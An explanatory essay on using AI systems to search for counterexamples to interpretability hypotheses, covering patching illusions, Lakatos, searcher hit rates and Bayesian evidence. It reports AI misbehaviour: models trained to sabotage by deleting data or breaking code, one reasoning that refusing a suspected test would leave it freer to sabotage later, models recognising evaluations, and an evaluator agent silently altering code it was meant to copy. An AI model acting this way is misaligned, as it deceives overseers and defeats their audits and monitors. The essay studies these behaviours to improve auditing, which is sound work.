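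Along the direction in which units 1 and 2 rise together, a run's position is the average of the two units, which is 0.5 when the input is 1 and 2.5 when the input is 5. To move the first run to the second run's position, the experimenter has to add 2 to both units.

| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with the combined direction from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
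| Input 1, with all of units 1 and 2 from input 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The inputs differ in unit 1, and the swap changes the output to 5 by pushing part of that difference into unit 2, which is normally inactive. This creates the illusion that the combined direction carries the number. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like unit 1 disconnected and one like unit 2 dormant. They reported a case of this illusion in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task.

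The illusion can lead a tester to think the swap confirms that the combined direction carries the number, or that it refutes the true claim that units 1 and 2 play no part. Both conclusions are wrong, because replacing the two units completely has no effect, as the last row of the table shows. A searcher that reports a counterexample based on a single direction should therefore also replace the whole component with its value from the same second input. If the effect disappears, the counterexample needs another explanation before it counts.

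In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues objected to Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion. They showed that explanations most people would find intuitive and desirable can also meet it, so a test based on it would reject good explanations along with bad ones. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions.

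The reply does not dispute that a swap can work through a normally silent pathway, but it disagrees about how to recognise the harmful cases, since a direction that really carries information can also have one part that later layers ignore and another that rarely varies. The absurd gender rule that *Parasite Features* fitted to Pythia-1b shows that harmful cases do occur with trained maps, so it makes sense to require a second kind of experiment without treating every direction with these two parts as an illusion.

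The choice of ablation can also decide whether a circuit passes. *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, a documentation page for a set of circuit tests, warns that patching scores depend on the ablation method and on the prompts, and credits the first point to 2024 work by Miller and colleagues. If a circuit fails when the rest of the model receives activations from other sentences but passes when it receives average activations, the two tests are measuring different things. The hypothesis should therefore specify which ablation it covers. A searcher can still report results under other ablations as evidence of how far the claim extends.

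### How much of the checking AI can do

MechEvalAgent (Bai et al., ICML 2026) provides the best evidence so far on whether AI can do these checks. It evaluates whole research projects rather than isolated counterexamples, but it makes many of the same checks, and its verdicts mostly matched those of human experts.

MechEvalAgent's advantage over the experts was greatest on checks that require running code. Only MechEvalAgent found 55% of the reproducibility problems, compared with 23% of the coherence problems, which concern how well the claims, plan and results fit together. It also corrected an expert who had criticised an agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without justification. The code showed that the agent switched only after a loading failure. Human evaluators took 2.2 hours per project on average, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for projects by AI agents and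 about an hour for those by people.

The human experts found 20 problems that MechEvalAgent missed. In one project, an agent reported a neuron's support value of +0.13 as an average over all the tasks, when it came from a translation task alone. Bai and colleagues say that the problems only people found involve judgements of interpretation and scope. This suggests that AI systems can already do much of the rerunning and code reading, but people should still decide whether a counterexample falls within the hypothesis's scope.

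When Bai and colleagues did not let the evaluator run code, it failed too many projects. A reviewer that cannot run code might mistake missing evidence for a real flaw. Even when it could run code, MechEvalAgent sometimes ran only selected functions or silently altered code it was supposed to copy exactly. An independent rerun should therefore record the code that actually ran.

AI systems do worse when they can't check an answer by running something. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better proposal for AI safety research in each of 92 pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the proposals, and experienced researchers had scored them. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Random guessing would give 50%, and each model's result is uncertain by about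 10 percentage points, so even the best score is barely distinguishable from chance.

Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, scoring 69%. If those pairs are part of the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answer the same question, models focus too much on how well each one answers it. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

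The comparison may be unfair to both the researchers and Fable 5. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 reasoned in very little text and could not search the web. Agreement between the researchers was also only 53% at first. It rose to 68% after they discussed their disagreements in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that people felt strongly confident about.

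The low scores do not contradict MechEvalAgent's results, because judging a proposal is a different task from checking an experiment. The scores matter more after a valid counterexample has been found, when someone has to decide which revision of the hypothesis is worth pursuing.

### Revising the mechanism or excluding the case

When a counterexample refutes a hypothesis, researchers can revise the proposed mechanism, narrow the claim's scope, accept an error rate or abandon the claim. Any of these may be reasonable, but some revisions only make the claim consistent with the counterexample and add nothing new about the network.

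The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied this problem in mathematics. His *Proofs and Refutations* is a classroom dialogue about Euler's rule for solids with flat faces, which relates the numbers of vertices, edges and faces:

$$V - E + F = 2$$

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, so the rule holds. A picture frame with bevelled sides has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0 instead. The students propose several ways to deal with such cases.

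One response is to declare that a picture frame was never a proper polyhedron. Lakatos calls this monster-barring, because it changes the definition just to keep the awkward case out. Another is to restrict the rule to a class that seems safe, such as convex solids, which have no dents or holes. The rule is true for these, but the restriction also excludes many solids that obey it, such as an L-shaped block, and doesn't explain why the frame breaks it.

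Lakatos prefers to go back to the proof and look for the step that fails. The proof in the dialogue begins by removing one face and stretching the remaining surface flat. That works for a cube but not for a picture frame, because of the hole through the middle. The students can make this step a condition of the theorem. The new version explains why the picture frame fails, still covers the L-shaped block, and predicts that other solids with a hole through them will fail at the same step.

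A mechanistic hypothesis has steps, so when a counterexample appears, the hypothesis's author should find out which step failed and derive the new limits of the claim from that step. The revised hypothesis should then predict results on untested inputs or interventions.

Claude's work on head 16.1 in the arithmetic circuit meets this standard. Claude proposed that the head is a backup, rather than rescuing its refuted claim by adding "except on these prompts". The new claim predicted the result of an experiment that Claude had not yet run and that could have contradicted it.

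Adding components until a circuit passes is harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of heads and positions to the indirect-object circuit. These helped it reproduce the model's errors on new sentences, so they did more than fix known failures. But nobody has said what all of them do. The larger circuit therefore gives a better account of where the computation happens but adds only a little to the explanation of how it works.

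Narrowing a hypothesis's scope is legitimate if there is a reason for the new boundary and people can tell which inputs fall inside it before they see the result. For example, the hypothesis could be limited to sentences in which each name occurs at most twice, because the proposed algorithm counts names. Limiting it to sentences on which the circuit agrees with the model would not be legitimate, because that would make the claim true by definition.

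Accepting an error rate turns a claim about every case into a claim about a proportion of cases. This is useful if the rate is measured on new data and someone can explain why it is good enough. However, the exceptions remain unexplained, and they may all belong to one important kind of input. Abandoning the claim makes sense when each repair adds another special case and none predicts anything new.

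### Kisses and necklaces

The indirect-object circuit's failures on sentences about a kiss or a necklace show how these choices differ in practice. The best pair to start with is the one about Jacob's necklace, because its two inputs differ only in their names. In that pair, the model answers "Stephen" and the circuit answers "Jacob".

If the counterexample reproduces, an author who claims only that the circuit matches the model on average can keep the hypothesis unchanged and report the counterexample as a known exception.

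An author who wants a claim about every sentence could exclude kisses and necklaces. This would remove two of the eight objects in the dataset, but leave open whether the claim holds for love letters, wedding rings or any other object outside it. Lakatos called this exception-barring, which means excluding the counterexamples without examining the proof.

The output suggests which step failed. "Jacob" is the repeated name, which the algorithm should discard. The full model does discard it, so components outside the circuit may be helping with that step when the sentence has a romantic object. A revised hypothesis could be that certain extra heads detect such objects and strengthen the signal against the repeated name.

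A searcher could test this version in several ways. It could write sentences with new romantic objects and control sentences with objects such as an umbrella. The original circuit should fail more often on the romantic sentences than on the controls. The searcher could also restore the omitted heads one at a time, giving each the activation it has on the original sentence, until the circuit answers "Stephen". If romantic objects cause the failures, the heads that repair the necklace sentence should also repair the love-letter sentence and have little effect on the umbrella sentence.

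The romantic explanation may well fail these tests, because some of the worst pairs involve a basketball, which is hard to connect to romance. The cause could instead be a particular template, the names, or how often a word appeared in training. If so, researchers would drop the romantic explanation but still have a list of sentences on which the circuit is incomplete.

### The objection that every precise hypothesis will fail

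The proposal assumes that some hypotheses are close enough to the truth that a counterexample would tell researchers something new. Buck Shlegeris, who co-authored causal scrubbing, gives a reason to doubt this. In a later review on Redwood Research's post, he predicts that interpretability research will not produce very faithful explanations of models larger than toy models, and says that nobody has ever produced one. A commenter there interprets this as referring to explanations that people can fully understand, which leaves open whether researchers can find useful circuits without labelling every part.

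Shlegeris thinks the main contribution of causal scrubbing was its negative results. Induction heads turned out to be more complicated than many people had claimed, and the method gave mediocre results for the indirect-object circuit. These findings led his team to stop working on interpretability a few months later. He now thinks measures of faithfulness matter little, because researchers can't produce the explanations they are supposed to measure.

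The objection to the proposal goes further than Shlegeris does. If every understandable explanation of a large model leaves something out, every precise hypothesis has a counterexample somewhere, and a good enough searcher will find it. People would then know the result before the search began. Tests of published circuits lend this some support. All four circuits from trained models that Shi and colleagues tested failed their strict test of equivalence, and the well-known indirect-object circuit also failed their other two strict tests.

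A hypothesis can be precise without being complete or exact. He and colleagues certified 220 claims about attention heads, each with a numerical threshold, and a searcher could have refuted any of them by showing that the success rate was below that threshold. These claims cover much less than a full description of a mechanism would, but they show that a precise claim about a language model can be true.

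John Wentworth makes a more general case for partial claims in a comment on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* He suggests looking for a small set of variables that almost completely determines some other part of the network. Such a finding rules out every other influence on that part, even if nobody knows how the variables determine it. A searcher could look for a counterexample by holding the variables fixed and checking whether anything else changes that part. Wentworth thinks the variables have to determine it quite precisely for the finding to be useful, perhaps to 99% or more. Rohin Shah replies that circuit research is already trying to do this, and that the difficulty is reaching 99% while keeping the set small.

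Graded scores are another answer, since a hypothesis that recovers 90% of the behaviour is better than one that recovers 40%, even if both are false. But it is hard to know what score is good enough. In another comment, an author of causal scrubbing says that a score of 95% would have made the explanation seem basically correct, but that the much lower scores they got could mean it was anything from adequate to worthless for making AI systems safe. Causal scrubbing is also too strict for some graded claims. If a component records a continuous quantity, the method does not allow swapping two inputs whose values are almost equal. Redwood Research worked on a generalised version that permits such swaps with different probabilities, but had not settled how to combine two hypotheses in it.

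A practical use can provide the missing standard. Shlegeris recommends judging techniques by how well they perform on a task, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements used to supervise it. The earlier comment on scores suggests asking whether an explanation helps people construct inputs that fool the model. If it does, the explanation is good enough for that purpose, whatever its score. This also gives the agent a clearer target, because a counterexample counts if it would make the explanation fail at its intended use.

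Large interpretability teams have moved in this direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly and measuring progress by experiment. Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main focus had been to understand networks' mechanisms fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

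This shift is consistent with Shlegeris's view, but Lindsey justifies it largely by the present needs of safety work, which don't imply that complete explanations are impossible. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people need other ways to monitor them. Developers also need to find out why a model misbehaved, which often depends on what was happening inside it at the time.

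Some researchers have become more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that people often failed to understand neurons because of ordinary faults in older networks and in the tools for studying them. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. Improving the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata proposes using agents to test explanations by running experiments on a large scale. The result weakens the objection but doesn't answer it, because a network of understandable neurons could still combine them in ways that nobody can summarise.

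The turn towards practical work changes which hypotheses a searcher is likely to receive. For example, a monitor that reads a model's activations depends on a claim such as "this pattern is present whenever the model is hiding a disallowed action". The claim explains very little of the network, but its scope is the traffic the monitor will process, and its tolerance is the number of missed cases and false alarms the monitor's operators can accept. A single missed case may lead them to change the monitor, even if no one ever writes a complete account of the model.

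## How often a searcher finds a flaw that exists

If a searcher finds no cases that such a monitor misses, the operator still needs to know whether the searcher would have found one if any existed. The hit rate is the probability that a given searcher finds a counterexample when the hypothesis is false, and it largely determines how much evidence a failed search provides about the hypothesis.

Nobody can learn the hit rate from ordinary use, because people don't know which of the surviving hypotheses are false. To measure it, researchers have to give the searcher hypotheses whose truth they already know, with true and false ones mixed together and unlabelled. They can then calculate two rates:

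$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{false hypotheses refuted}}{\text{false hypotheses tested}} \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{true hypotheses reported as refuted}}{\text{true hypotheses tested}}$$

Suppose a searcher receives 40 false hypotheses and 40 true ones. It finds counterexamples to 30 of the false ones, a hit rate of 75%, and wrongly reports counterexamples to 4 of the true ones, a false-alarm rate of 10%. With only 40 false hypotheses, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 60% to 86%.

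The test needs true hypotheses because a searcher that rejected everything would otherwise look perfect. Gemini's rejection of all 248 supposed reasoning features was hard to interpret without true hypotheses for comparison. A refutation of a false hypothesis should count only if the counterexample is valid, since a searcher can reject a false claim for a bad reason.

The researchers' own answers also have to be right. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) tests whether language models can disprove mathematical statements, using 1,058 problems from four textbooks of counterexamples. The software that translated the problems into formal language made some mistakes, so the paper reports how many problems each model solved instead of a success rate.

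### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers can be sure that a claim about a mechanism is false if they built the mechanism themselves. They can build one with Tracr, the compiler behind two of the circuits that Shi and colleagues tested, but compiled weights look very different from trained weights. InterpBench therefore trains small transformers to follow a known program. During training, it swaps activations between inputs and penalises the network whenever its output differs from what the program predicts.

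Researchers can produce false hypotheses by taking the true description of a network whose mechanism is known and changing one detail. Software engineers do something similar in mutation testing, where they plant small bugs in a program and count how many its tests catch.

False claims about Khan and colleagues' network, which calculates the running fraction of "x" in a string of letters, would vary in how hard they are to refute. If a claim assigns the averaging to the wrong head, a searcher should be able to refute it as soon as they swap that head's output. A claim that the right head gives each "x" extra weight, which was HyVE's mistake, is much harder to refute. A combined hit rate for both kinds of claim is not very informative unless researchers also report the rate for each kind.

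Researchers also need to check that each altered claim predicts something different from the original within its scope. Changing "quicksort" to "mergesort" in a one-box description would leave no counterexample to find, so a failed search should not count as a miss.

The 84 circuits that Khan and colleagues assembled could be used in such a test, though HyVE's scores on them measure how well it describes a circuit, not how often it catches a false description. Small networks built to follow a program tend to lack the complications of ordinary language models, such as the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit. A high hit rate on these networks would therefore be necessary but not sufficient for trusting a searcher on a larger model.

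### Auditing games

Researchers have measured detection rates in large language models mostly through auditing games. One group plants a behaviour in a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. In July 2025, Anthropic reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that one of its agents found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One copy subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic researchers nothing but positive feedback. The team instilled each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess to it. The combinations gave 56 models.

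The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the model under audit and use one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged that at least one described the planted behaviour. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
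| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many prompts with the start of the model's answer already written | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing system | 30.9% |
| Steering, which adds an "honesty" direction to the model's activations | 22.3% |

In the three most successful setups, a second language model wrote the prompts. When the agent had to write them itself, the same techniques did no better than plain chat. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. Steering hurt the search because the steered models often produced false confessions of faults, which the agent then pursued.

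A better steering tool can reverse that result. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of about 83% to 91% with a new honesty direction, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. These figures cover only the models trained on documents, which are easier to audit. On the same kinds of models, Sheshadri and colleagues had already reached 83% to 87% with text completion. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is well behind the best current models, so a stronger one would probably do better with every tool.

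Success rates for individual behaviours differ widely from the averages. With chat alone, the agent identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it identified opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs on one of the easier types of model. Repeating a search helps less with flaws that the searcher rarely finds. If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, five runs would find the behaviour 89% of the time, compared with 28% if the chance were 1 in 16.

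### What these rates leave out

Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, and the agent gets no penalty for wrong guesses. The benchmark therefore can't show how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a normal model.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly; coin tosses would do so about 3% of the time. Five models are too few to estimate precisely how often an auditor would catch a saboteur or wrongly flag a benign model, and the saboteurs were not trained to hide their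 sabotage.

The agent's own reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had almost always flagged the other two saboteurs' behavior correctly in individual conversations, but its summaries left this out, and averaging the scores obscured it among many milder problems. The human found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A searcher can therefore find a counterexample and still fail to report the flaw. Researchers measuring a hit rate should record these misses separately, because a better summary might fix them without further searching.

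An auditor also differs from a searcher in having no stated hypothesis to test. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent often saw relevant evidence without working out what the behaviour was. With chat alone, it rarely discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, because it had no reason to mention Anthropic. Given the hypothesis "this model gives everyone equally critical feedback, whoever they work for", a searcher could have sent the model the same essay while posing as users with different employers. Such a precise claim should be easier to refute than the success rates in *AuditBench* suggest. A vague claim, such as "this model has no hidden loyalties", would leave the searcher with much the same problem as the auditor.

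### Breaking incorrect programs

REFUTE, a benchmark from February 2025, is closer to the proposal because it gives a model a specific false claim to attack. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) built it for *Can Language Models Falsify?* from 324 incorrect programs submitted to programming contests. The claim in each case is that the program solves its contest problem. The model has to produce a permitted input on which the program gives the wrong answer, and a computer checks this by running a correct program on the same input.

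The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, found a failing input for fewer than 9% of the incorrect programs, although judging by its contest rating, it could probably solve about 49% of the problems from scratch. Showing it a correct solution raised its score only to 9.3%.

The low scores partly reflect how Sinha and colleagues chose the programs. They removed the 14% that random inputs could break within a minute, because they wanted to test reasoning about the code. A searcher's success rate on real hypotheses would include these easy cases.

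A simple automated search did better for some models. The model wrote a program that generated random inputs and compared the incorrect program's answers with those of a correct program. DeepSeek-V3 found failing inputs for 15.1% of the incorrect programs when it was given the correct program, but only 4.0% when it had to write the correct program itself. Interpretability research resembles the first case, because the network under study always supplies the correct output. A searcher can run the network on thousands of inputs and compare its outputs with the hypothesis's predictions.

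These scores are mainly of historical interest. They come from models available in early 2025, and more recent evidence on how well models refute claims comes from other tasks.

### Testing outside the hypothesis

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, June 2026) adapts a classic psychology experiment by Peter Wason. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a hidden rule, and let them propose other triples to find out what it was. Many people guessed "even numbers increasing by two" and tried triples such as 8, 10, 12. The real rule was "any increasing numbers", so their triples always fitted it too, and they never learned that their guess was too narrow.

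In the new version, a language model sees three words, such as the names of a bat, a bird and a tarsier, and has to discover that the hidden category is "animal". It has up to 20 turns to propose other words or guess the category. Before each test, it states its current hypothesis.

The same situation arises with claims about features. If a person says that a feature responds only to fish when it responds to all animals, texts about fish will never refute the claim, so the searcher has to try a text the claim doesn't cover, such as one about a horse. If the person instead says that the feature responds to all animals when it responds only to fish, the horse text is one the claim covers, and it refutes the claim. The searcher usually doesn't know whether a claim is too narrow or too broad, so it needs to test both texts the claim covers and texts it doesn't.

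Bertolazzi and colleagues gave 12 models 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, finding the category in 75% of its games, while GPT-5-Nano, the smallest OpenAI model tested, found it in 12%. Models without special training in reasoning found it in at most 41%. These models tested words that fitted their own hypothesis in 66% to 82% of tests, compared with about a quarter for some of the reasoning models.

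The researchers also measured how often a test conclusively refuted the model's current hypothesis. The rate ranged from 18.0% for Llama-4-Maverick to 59.2% for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-5.2-Chat won the most games with a refutation rate of 49.5%, so refuting hypotheses was not the only skill that mattered. In nearly all the games it lost, it had at some point tried a rule about spelling, such as the number of vowels, rather than one about meaning.

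A statistical analysis that accounted for differences between models still found much lower odds of success in games with more confirming tests. However, the games were designed so that the first hypothesis would usually be too narrow, which makes tests outside it unusually valuable. The models also wrote and revised their own hypotheses, whereas a searcher under the proposal would receive a fixed one from a person. Newer models may do considerably better, but it is still worth checking whether any searcher favors confirming tests.

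### Why mathematics is easier

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture shows how much AI can achieve when the hypothesis is exact and a counterexample is quick to verify. The conjecture specifies every condition a map must meet, so nobody could argue that the new map was out of scope. Ramos and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to check the whole argument and to confirm that the map has no polynomial inverse.

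Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged extends the three-dimensional counterexample to every higher dimension, so the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions, though the two-dimensional case remains open. A counterexample to a hypothesis about one head in GPT-2 small doesn't extend to other networks in this way, and even for that head, someone has to judge whether it counts.

Mathematicians could also explain the Jacobian counterexample quickly. A day after the announcement, Terence Tao showed on his blog, What's new, that the map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same output. Researchers who find that a circuit fails on a sentence about a necklace may have no comparable theory to explain the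 failure.

A famous success is weak evidence of the hit rate, because people rarely hear about the searches that failed. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, avoided this problem by choosing 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers. They asked OpenAI models to prove or refute each one, then gave the unresolved conjectures to a stronger model along with the earlier attempts.

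| Model | Conjectures attempted | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 |

The models proposed 70 counterexamples, but their hit rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 75 unresolved conjectures are false. If every proposed counterexample and proof is correct, the hit rate is between 48% (if all 75 are false) and 100% (if none are). A hit rate should also be reported with the number of attempts allowed, because a searcher that stopped after the first attempt would have missed 21 of the 70 proposed counterexamples in the table.

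Some of these counterexamples depend on careless wording. One uses the trivial group, which has a single element, and another uses a graph with a single point. The mathematicians probably meant to exclude such cases, and the models had instructions to read each conjecture as its authors intended. Claims about networks are usually less exact than published conjectures, so a searcher should find even more counterexamples of this kind. Researchers should count them separately, because they help people write a better hypothesis but people learn nothing about the mechanism from them.

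### When a measured hit rate misleads

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and easily interpreted part of it, while a behaviour that arises by itself might be spread more widely. The agent's success rate also depended heavily on how they planted the flaw. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the rate for natural flaws.

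Planted flaws can also be harder to find than ordinary mistakes. While assembling REFUTE, Sinha and colleagues found and removed 21 programs that had been deliberately written to fail only when the input contained one particular, unlikely number. A searcher that missed such a trap could still be good at finding ordinary mistakes.

Researchers could reduce this problem by including hypotheses that people once believed and later refuted, such as the simple account of induction heads that recovered only 35% of the loss. These contain natural mistakes, but a searcher may have learned the published refutation in training. Hypotheses with recent, unpublished refutations would make a better test.

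The searcher may also share blind spots with whoever planted or checked the flaws. In *AuditBench*, one Claude model generated the example conversations used to plant behaviours, and another did the auditing. Jenne and colleagues had every proposed solution reviewed by a new instance of the model that wrote it. The reviewer accepted 84% of the solutions, but the authors caution that it might make the same mathematical errors as the solver.

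Blind spots also limit how much a second searcher adds. Suppose two searchers each have a hit rate of 60%. If their misses are independent, both will miss a flaw 16% of the time. If they always miss the same flaws, both will miss a flaw 40% of the time, the same as one searcher alone. Researchers can find out which case is closer by giving both searchers the same false hypotheses and counting the ones that neither refutes.

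Using models from different companies might not be enough to find a flaw. When Sinha and colleagues asked models from several developers to search with random inputs, the models often failed for the same reason, a faulty reference program they had written. Changing the method can help even with a single model, as when random search broke 6% of the programs that o3-mini's other strategies had missed. In *AuditBench*, the agent with Petri's summaries identified a tendency to agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but it did much worse on the animal-welfare behaviour.

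The searcher may also recognise the test. AISI reported in December 2026 that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That evaluation concerned the model's own conduct, so it doesn't show how the model would search for counterexamples. But a searcher that can tell a calibration exercise from real work may put more effort into the exercise, which would make the measured hit rate too high. Researchers can make this less likely by mixing hypotheses they know are false into the searcher's ordinary assignments, in the same format as the rest.

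In an auditing game, the model under audit may also recognise the test. When one of the saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained was asked to release another model without permission, it wrote in its reasoning that the request might be a test and that refusing might earn it more freedom to sabotage later, and then it refused. Test recognition is less of a concern for claims about a small circuit, where the searcher can read and replace the activations directly.

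Finally, rewards affect which counterexamples a searcher reports, so a hit rate measured under one set of rewards may not hold under another. A system rewarded for every refutation will tend to report doubtful ones, while one penalised heavily for false alarms may withhold a valid but surprising counterexample. To detect withheld results, people can keep the full record of the searcher's experiments and check it for counterexamples missing from the report.

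### Measuring the full scheme

None of these studies measures the full scheme, in which an AI system tries to refute people's hypotheses about a network's mechanism, some of which are known to be false. REFUTE includes claims known to be false, but they are about programs, and it has no true claims with which to measure how often a searcher reports a flaw that doesn't exist. The auditing games use real language models, but their auditors look for unknown behaviours instead of trying to refute a stated mechanism. Khan and colleagues' circuits have known mechanisms, but HyVE generates its own hypotheses about them.

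An inexpensive first study could use 100 components from networks with known mechanisms. People would write a true description and a subtly false one for each component, and the searcher would receive all 200 in random order. If it refuted 80 of the 100 false descriptions, the margin of error on its hit rate would be about 8 percentage points. The researchers could then repeat the test on trained language models, using claims that a careful experiment has already confirmed or refuted, and measure how far the hit rate falls.

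## What a search that finds nothing shows

Researchers can use a searcher's measured hit rate to calculate how much a failed search should raise their confidence in a hypothesis. Suppose people check every counterexample the searcher reports, so a true hypothesis always survives. A false hypothesis survives only if the searcher misses its flaw, which happens with probability $1-s$, where $s$ is the hit rate.

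Let $H$ mean that the hypothesis is true and $N$ that the search finds nothing. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(H\mid N)}{P(\text{not }H\mid N)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(N\mid H)}{P(N\mid \text{not }H)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{1}{1-s}$$

A failed search multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by $1/(1-s)$, where $s$ is the hit rate, the chance that the search finds a counterexample if the hypothesis is false. A 90% hit rate raises the odds tenfold, but a 9% hit rate, roughly what the best model achieved on the incorrect programs in REFUTE, raises them by only about a tenth.

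| Hit rate | Odds multiplied by | Probability, starting from 50% | Probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.1 | 52% | 11% |
| 50% | 2 | 67% | 18% |
| 90% | 10 | 91% | 53% |
| 99% | 100 | 99% | 92% |

The starting probability matters as much as the hit rate. Someone who thinks nearly every precise account of a large model is false might give a new one a 1% chance of being true. If a searcher with a 99% hit rate then found nothing, that chance would rise to only about 50%.

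People will also sometimes accept an invalid counterexample and reject a true hypothesis. If this happens to a true hypothesis with probability $f$, a search that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by $(1-f)/(1-s)$. With a hit rate $s$ of 75% and a false-alarm rate $f$ of 10%, the factor is 3.6 instead of 4. If a searcher refutes true and false hypotheses equally often, the factor is 1, and surviving its search is not evidence for a hypothesis.

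### Repeating a failed search

Ten independent searches, each with a 9% chance of finding a flaw, will all miss it with probability 0.91¹⁰, or about 0.39. If all ten find nothing, the probability that a hypothesis is correct rises from 50% to 72%. But ten copies of one model may all miss the same flaws. In that case, the other nine searches add nothing, and the probability rises only to 52%, as it would after one search.

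Repeated failed searches can be weaker evidence for a hypothesis than they seem, even when the searches are independent, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all false hypotheses have an easy flaw, which each search finds 90% of the time, and the other half have a hard one, which each search finds 9% of the time. If a hypothesis starts with a 50% chance of being true, ten failed searches raise that to 84%. Using the average hit rate of 49.5% for every search would wrongly give 99.9%. Once the first few failures have nearly ruled out an easy flaw, each further failure is only weak evidence against a hard one.

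### Popper, Mayo and Sober

The calculation assumes that a hypothesis about a network has a probability, an assumption some philosophers of science reject. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper argues that people should assess which tests a hypothesis has withstood instead of asking how probable it is. He calls a hypothesis "corroborated" if it has survived serious attempts to refute it, but he does not think corroboration makes it probable.

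Popper argued that a claim that rules out more is less likely to be true before anyone tests it. "This head copies the repeated name in all 15 templates" can't be more probable than "this head copies the repeated name in the first template", because the first claim implies the second. Researchers who wanted only high probabilities would therefore choose claims that rule out very little. Popper wanted researchers to make bold claims and try hard to refute them. The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that Popper's corroboration only records how a claim did in past tests. It gives no reason to rely on the claim tomorrow, and the operator of a monitor has to decide whether to rely on it.

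Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, also avoids assigning probabilities to hypotheses, but she thinks surviving a test can be evidence for one. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she argues that data support a claim only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. The evidence from a search that finds nothing therefore depends on the search's hit rate. A search that finds 90% of flaws can support a hypothesis, while one that finds 9% provides practically no evidence, however many experiments it ran.

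Elliott Sober measures evidence by comparing how probable an observation is under two hypotheses. His main example is the fossil record. Suppose an intermediate form certainly existed if two species share an ancestor, and had a 10% chance of existing if they don't. Suppose palaeontologists also have a 1% chance of finding a fossil of the form if it existed. Finding one favours common ancestry by 10 to 1. Finding none favours separate ancestry by only 0.999 to 0.990, or about 1.01 to 1. Failing to find a fossil is therefore very weak evidence against common ancestry, because palaeontologists were unlikely to find one even if the form existed.

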